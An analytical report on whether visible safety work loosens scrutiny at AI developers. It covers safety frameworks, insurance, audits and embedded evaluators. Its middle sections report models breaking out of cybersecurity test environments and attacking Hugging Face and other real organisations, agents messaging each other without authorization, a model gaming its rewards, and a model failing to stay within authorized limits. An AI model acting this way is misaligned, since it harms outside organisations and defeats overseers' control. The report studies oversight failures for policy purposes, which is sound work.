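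One of the new reports soon revealed a gap in Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic had used filters since May 2025 to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons, and in February 2026 it cited them as proof that the old policy had worked. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters didn't cover its contractors' chats until April 2026, eleven months after they were introduced. Staff may have assumed that the filters covered everything, which would be reassurance, or someone may have set up the contractors' system without them. Contractors are far fewer and easier to trace than the public, so the gap was probably less dangerous than its size suggests.

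### How the other frameworks changed

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Under the first version, OpenAI scored models on cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, persuasion, and autonomous action. It could deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. The second version has just two levels, "High" and "Critical", and requires adequate safeguards at each.

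Whether this is stricter depends on how OpenAI judges "adequate", just as the earlier rule depended on how it judged remaining risk. Two other changes are easier to classify. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said its product rules would cover it instead. This moves the risk into ordinary review, which is where care is most likely to decline if this report's hypothesis is right. OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival.

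Google DeepMind added a similar condition in February 2025, when it wrote that its use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted comparable measures. By the end of that year, three leading developers had published safety standards that they could relax in response to competitors. Meta promised in its framework, also from February 2025, to stop developing a model if it posed a "critical" risk that the company couldn't reduce. xAI published a draft that month, missed its own three-month deadline for a final version, and released one in August. One of its conditions for deployment was that a model should lie in fewer than half of its answers on a particular test, which is a lenient limit.

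None of the companies said it was relaxing a framework because other safety work had made the old rules unnecessary. OpenAI came closest when it said that different rules would cover persuasion. The clauses about rivals are better evidence that competition weakens safety promises, and they seem to have spread between companies much as the frameworks did.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack computer systems, the kind of test a safety framework calls for. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company gave the models fewer safeguards than it gives released ones because it wanted to learn what they could do. It relied on an isolated environment, which it had tested, to keep them away from outside systems.

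OpenAI had a review system that checked the actions of agents in its released products, and monitors that read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but neither covered these tests. OpenAI had a reason to leave off filters that block dangerous actions, because they would have hidden what the models could do. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts a person.

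OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. That claim may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. OpenAI also found that the instructions and controls in its ordinary ChatGPT product made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test.

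OpenAI staff had several chances to step in before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed unauthorized internet access and messages between agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on June 27, and on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. On July 4, a shared service failed under the load from the agents. Security staff repaired it and the tests resumed, but the people leading that response didn't know what the internal team had seen in May. The attack followed a week later. OpenAI didn't realize until July 20 that its own models were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), it found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

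In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security specialist Jake Williams called the lack of extra monitoring after the early signs "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI accepted that some of those signs should have prompted an earlier response, but said little about why they didn't. Staff may have trusted the isolated environment, thought another team was dealing with the problem, or wanted to finish the evaluation on time.

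Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The warnings came in May and June, before that period, so the published account of how staff handled them is OpenAI's own.

OpenAI has since required monitoring in all testing and reinforcement learning in which its more capable models can use tools. It also wrote clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, staff could let the evaluation continue without showing that the alarm was false.

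### Anthropic's single layer of defense

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The tests took place in an environment built by an outside company, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet without either of them knowing, and the models had been told that it wasn't.

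In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had "been largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. If reviewers had picked 1% of the 141,006 runs at random, they would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. With 10%, the chance would still have been below half.

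In August 2026, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the full search had missed. It then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. In a congressional letter based on the first three incidents, Rep. Casar's office complained that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. Two of the three affected organizations hadn't noticed either. A company that has disclosed no such incident may therefore not have looked. Axios notes that Meta also found that its models had attacked real systems during tests.

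A few months earlier, in April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to protect its systems. It later wrote, "What this work missed was evaluations". This resembles the pattern in question, with visible safety work in one place and weak scrutiny in another, but the effort can't have created the gap because the January incident came before it. At most, it made the gap harder to notice by giving managers reason to think they had dealt with security.

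The documents offer better evidence of a different kind of reassurance. Anthropic wrote that a test containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", but that test environments need the same security as any other system running its models. In effect, both companies had protected their products better than the tests meant to show whether those products were dangerous. The safety work itself increased the risk each time the companies ran a powerful model without its usual safeguards. However, neither company says that its staff trusted the tests because they were for safety, and ordinary neglect of internal tools would look the same.

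Anthropic was also too confident about what it found. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In a later assessment, it withdrew that judgment because it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of such serious misbehavior. When Anthropic tried its new safeguards on the old incidents, those that block actions as they happen worked reliably, but one that reviews records afterwards would have missed the worst incidents.

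### When the companies slowed down

Anthropic discarded or paused its own work several times before any outsider knew of the incidents. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on one model because the model had started to game its rewards. By spring it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks models practise on, "faster than our systems could vet them". In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and required staff to fix those environments before using them again.

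The security drive that began the same month took more resources. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work. This is the strongest evidence in the records against the hypothesis, because a company known for safety shifted effort from product launches to the ordinary checks that its reputation should weaken if the hypothesis is right. The shift came about two months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so the two decisions also show that a framework's wording poorly predicts a company's conduct.

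Anthropic described these steps only at the end of August, when it was defending its record, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the details. Some are unflattering, which makes them more credible. For example, Anthropic admitted that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about training environments, so flawed environments stayed in use longer.

The frameworks also led companies to take precautions they might not otherwise have taken. Anthropic says that its policy pushed it to develop better filters against weapons requests and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

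More pauses followed the summer's incidents. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as Nolan (2026) reported, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also moved staff to security and safety. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and resumed them with new controls. It paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some environments were still out of use at the end of August.

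In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause on training, tests and other uses in which its most capable models could operate tools. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. That month Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, and suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. In November OpenAI and Anthropic were still holding back more powerful models, according to the employees Mills spoke to.

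These later decisions are weaker evidence against licensing than they seem, because most of the pauses followed a public failure rather than a good act, and people often try to make amends after a failure. OpenAI also faced a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and requests from other states to preserve documents. Someone who thinks safety work makes companies careless could accept all these pauses and still expect shorter reviews once the attention fades.

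But the pauses do remove one of the doubts about Trammell's argument, that AI developers weren't holding back much and so had little restraint to lose. By late 2026 they had delayed models and training runs at real cost, so they now have restraint to lose if they come to trust the new monitors too much.

### The episodes compared

The table lists what each company had in place, what weakened, and whether a document connects the two. "No" means the published accounts give a different cause or none.

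| Episode | Visible safeguard | Scrutiny said to have loosened | Does a document link the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter tests (2025) | Automated tests | Testing time, from months to days | Yes, OpenAI credits automation |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | Safety reports on frontier models | Public reporting | Yes, OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Google's safety reports | Prompt public reporting | Partly, Google called the model experimental |
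| Llama 4 (2025) | Meta's framework | Publication of test scores | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI's draft framework | Prompt public reporting | No |
| OpenAI's framework rewrite (2025) | The framework and product rules | Tracking of persuasion | Partly, OpenAI said product rules would cover it |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 (2026) | Its policy and safety research | The promise to pause alone | Partly, it said pausing could cost it the ability to do safety research |
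| Anthropic's contractor chats (2025–26) | Weapons filters | Filtering of contractors' use | No |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face (2026) | Safeguards on products, monitors elsewhere | Monitoring of tests and response to warnings | No |
| Anthropic's test incidents (2026) | Safeguards on products, security drive | Checks on outside test environments | No, and the first incident came before the drive |
| Anthropic's security drive (2026) | Its policy and safety teams | None, since scrutiny increased | No |
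| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses (2026) | New monitors and controls | None, since scrutiny increased | No, the companies cite the incidents and rising capabilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra and Meta's Muse (2026) | Tests before release | None, since the companies held models back | Yes, but safety concerns led to more caution |

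## Which arrangements keep the rest of the company careful?

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic put more monitoring around their tests and training. Someone reviewing an email tool could still assume that another team had checked it, or have little to lose if nobody had. The remedy depends on why that reviewer would relax. The best-supported remedies change who pays for accidents or audits. Remedies for reassurance and moral licensing are mostly untested, and the outside evaluators who have started work at AI developers examine models much more than they examine product reviews.

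### Leaving the company part of the bill

Insurers lose money when their customers become careless, so they try to discourage it, most simply with a deductible. In the care model from earlier, a developer insured for three quarters of a $1 million loss spent $4,000 on care and had a 2% chance of an accident. With a $500,000 deductible instead, it would spend about $6,000 and have a 1.4% chance. An uninsured developer would have a 1% chance.

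An insurer can keep a developer careful by checking how much testing the developer does and setting the premium equal to the payout it expects. Suppose the insurer still covers three quarters of the loss. The premium is then $7,500 if the developer spends $9,000 on care, and $15,000 if it spends $4,000. Cutting care would save $5,000 but add $7,500 to the premium and $2,500 to the losses the developer expects to bear itself. It therefore keeps spending $9,000, as it would without insurance.

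Basing premiums on past losses is cheaper than basing them on inspections, but it works badly for rare accidents. A developer with a 1% yearly risk of a disaster has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and at a 2% yearly risk the chance is still 82%. An insurer that gave both developers a discount for a clean record would be repeating the mistake BP's executives made with injury rates.

Risk-based premiums have worked where insurers can see the risk. When one American state closed a public fund that paid for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks, owners had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* that leaks then fell by more than 20%, because insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace the tanks most likely to leak. But insurers would find it harder to check how carefully a reviewer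 considered an email tool than to check a tank's age.

Even under a well-designed insurance policy, the company pays the deductible. It affects the product manager only if the company passes it on, for example by charging the clean-up to her division's budget or holding back part of her bonus until the feature has run safely for two years.

### An insurer for catastrophes

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets two conditions for insurance to reduce harm overall, after allowing for the carelessness it causes. First, something must already be making companies too careless, such as a race for market share, an expected government rescue, overconfident founders, or too few assets to pay for the damage they might do. Otherwise the insurer has nothing to correct. Second, the insurer must be able and willing to hold losses down, which depends on the customer, the risk,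 the kind of insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Critics of regulation by insurance have collected cases where insurers underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

Trout concludes that the AI industry meets the first condition but that insurers are unlikely to meet the second unless the government steps in. He would require a few large developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through one specialized mutual, an insurer that its customers own. He would also ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to insure itself. A sole insurer can be strict without losing customers to a laxer rival. The members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so they have reason to put pressure on a careless member.

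This is still a proposal, and Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he says it did not fund the research. The proposal would also do little to keep the reviewer of the email tool careful. Trout finds that insurers can improve matters much less where the risk is small or falls on a company's own customers, because customers can already punish the company by leaving.

Insurance can also reassure people who should be watching. In the 2000s, European banks bought protection against bad loans from AIG, partly because regulators then let them hold less capital against those loans. AIG nearly collapsed in 2008. Unlike a filter, an insurer has a reason to keep checking because its own money is at stake, but that does little for the insured company if the insurer can't pay.

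### Making clear who has checked what

If staff relax because they think someone else has handled the risk, the company can tell them exactly who has handled what. At the invented developer, a named product manager could sign a statement before each launch listing the checks her team made and those it relied on others to make. She would remain responsible for the feature even if the safety team had looked at it. This avoids one problem with the banks' chief risk officers, because she is responsible for her own launches and colleagues can't rely on her to manage the risks of theirs.

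British bank regulators adopted a similar rule in 2016. Banks must name a senior manager for each important area of responsibility, and the regulators can penalize that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. In a later survey by one of the regulators, almost all firms said the rule had improved behavior. This is weak evidence that the rule worked, because firms have a motive to tell their regulator that it did, and the rule was not randomly assigned to some banks and not others.

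A safety case could also state what a safeguard doesn't cover. Each case covers one setting, so a case for a chatbot no longer applies once the chatbot can read and send email, and readers may miss this unless the document says so. Feakins and colleagues also object to proposals that would give pretraining its own safety case, because the stages of building a model affect one another. The same reasoning applies to a model and the tools a company later connects to it.

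But a list of gaps helps only if somebody has to close them. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards in the safety case "open" and another 30% unclassified, and had not told its customer how many. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. If the invented developer's case listed the email tool as "not covered", the launch should wait until a named person had covered it.

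Another approach is to cap exposure and not raise the cap automatically when a safeguard is added. Banking regulators once let a bank hold more assets for the same capital if its assets looked safer, so a bank could grow without adding capital whenever its assets appeared to become safer. After the 2008 crisis they added a leverage ratio, which limits a bank's total exposure to about 33 times its capital however safe the assets look. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, estimated that banks close to the limit responded by choosing somewhat riskier assets, but that the extra capital more than offset the added risk.

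For an AI developer, the cap could apply to launches, users or autonomous agents. The developer from earlier launched ten times as much and had 200 incidents a year instead of 100, because its safeguard stopped 80% of incidents rather than the expected 90%. If it had only doubled its launches until it saw the results, it would have expected 20 incidents and had about 40. It would have learned that the safeguard let through twice as many incidents as expected, with 160 fewer incidents.

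### Judging the feature instead of the company

If a good record makes managers feel entitled to take shortcuts, a company shouldn't use that record to set how much review a feature gets. The invented developer could require a full review of any feature that reads private messages, acts on a user's behalf or stores personal details, regardless of which team built it or how many prizes the company's safety work has won.

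Plain facts make better triggers for review than judgments, because moral credentials are supposed to work when conduct is ambiguous. Whether a tool can send email is a fact, but a company chooses whether to call a model "experimental" or "frontier", as Google and OpenAI showed in 2025. An Illinois law will make large developers explain which model changes are big enough to require a new review, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. That ties review to the change, but each developer will write its own definition, and the rule covers only models that could cause a catastrophe.

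Nobody has tested whether such triggers prevent licensing, but an experiment on factory inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that a company's record should still play some part. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports that the state's pollution regulator doubled its inspections of some factories, choosing the extra visits at random. These factories complied only slightly better. The researchers estimated that the visits the regulator chose itself, based on signs of pollution, produced three times as much improvement as the same number of random ones.

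A company should therefore review a product team's features more closely if the team has a bad record, but not less closely if it has a good one. Staff may also assume that a feature is harmless if it doesn't trigger a full review. The company could test that assumption by fully reviewing a few such features, picked at random.

### Who pays the auditor?

Gujarat required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution, and the factories chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes an earlier experiment in which Duflo and colleagues changed this for about half of 473 factories over two years. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate work.

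Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and factories cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations in response. Because most of the changes came together, the experiment doesn't show how much the payment mattered on its own. It also took place where a regulator could punish a factory that failed, so honest reports had consequences.

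This is the strongest evidence on outside checks at companies, and its implications for AI are mixed. A badly designed audit does harm if people believe it, because a factory with a clean report attracts less attention. But the design could be fixed, and fixing it changed the factories' behavior as well as the auditors' reports.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic began doing so in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16.

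| Evaluator | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No access to customer data or model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehavior by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
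| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine controls on them | OpenAI approves which staff it can talk to |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, and no publishing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most open. Six METR employees have company equipment, an office, and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six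 évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that it admitted the comparison was imperfect. Unlike a bank regulator, METR can't penalize the company it examines.

OpenAI's evaluators have much less freedom. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. But OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable,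 and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team may publicly explain the limits on its work.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four outside assessments of OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. None of them covers ordinary product review either. A product manager at OpenAI who hears that four outside organizations are examining the company's safety could easily overestimate how much of her work has been reviewed.

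Neither company has copied the Gujarat design. METR wasn't paid for its pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit the published summary (METR, 2026). Developers also still choose their evaluators and can withhold access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the British government's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be invited back.

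So far METR has criticized Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of AI systems doing AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought revealed little about the overall risk. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. In November it reviewed the August report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A check that can report bad news and change a document isn't probatively blind by Rae and Alexander's test.

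Outsiders can't easily judge that for themselves. The same day, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details could show rivals how to speed up. His statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), adds that this study was separate from the new evaluator program. His reason is fair, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR, much as it previously had to trust Anthropic.

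The size of the review team is another problem. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argued that six people can't audit a company like Anthropic, and that a team reading everything an employee can read will spend most of its time keeping up (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and handed much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered worse than a person's.

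A small safety team can make a company less safe if everyone else relaxes. Suppose the invented developer's staff catch 70% of serious flaws in new features, so 30% get through. Evaluators then start examining one feature in ten and catch 80% of the flaws that staff missed in it. If the staff stay as careful as before, 27.6% of flaws get through. If they relax and catch only 60%, 36.8% get through, which is more than the 30% that got through without evaluators.

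Whether staff relax probably depends on the evaluators' job. If evaluators catch what staff miss, staff can reasonably leave more to them. But if they grade the staff's own reviews, choose features without warning and report the results to the board, a careless reviewer has more to fear than before. The engineers who repeated measurements in Gujarat checked the auditors this way. Nuclear operators check each other this way too, and their grades affect what they pay for insurance.

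Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies has run ahead of the science, since nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Ordinary products are easier to check, because security testers already know how to look for problems such as leaks in an email tool. Yet outside evaluators have mostly ignored this part of the company.

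### Audits required by law

Illinois will be the first American state to make AI developers undergo audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, mainly affects developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing. From January 1, 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says that the public will get a redacted summary, while the full report goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. No audits have taken place yet, and the Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws.

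The law improves on voluntary evaluators in several ways. A developer can't decline the audit, and its large rivals have to pay for one too, so the audit puts it at little competitive disadvantage. Misleading the public about compliance with the framework becomes illegal a year earlier, in January 2027. Developers will also need anonymous channels for staff to report concerns. These could help with reassurance, because an engineer who finds that nobody checked a feature can say so without being seen as a troublemaker.

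However, it has familiar weaknesses. The developer hires the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. The auditor checks compliance with a document that the developer wrote, as Responsible Care's certifiers did, with no detectable benefit. The framework deals with catastrophes, which the law defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a developer could pass every audit while cutting its ordinary reviews from twelve days to five.

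The penalty may not worry a large company much. According to Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315*, the maximum is $3 million per violation, or 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest developer the audit rule covers. Customers or insurers might react more strongly than the state to a bad audit report, if the published summary is detailed enough.

Illinois could adopt parts of Gujarat's approach to auditing without waiting for new research. The state could assign the auditors and pay them by raising the fee developers already owe under the law. A second team could repeat part of each audit. To check whether care had slipped in areas the framework doesn't cover, auditors could also request a list of everything the developer launched that year, pick some features at random, and look at how long each review took and what the reviewers found.
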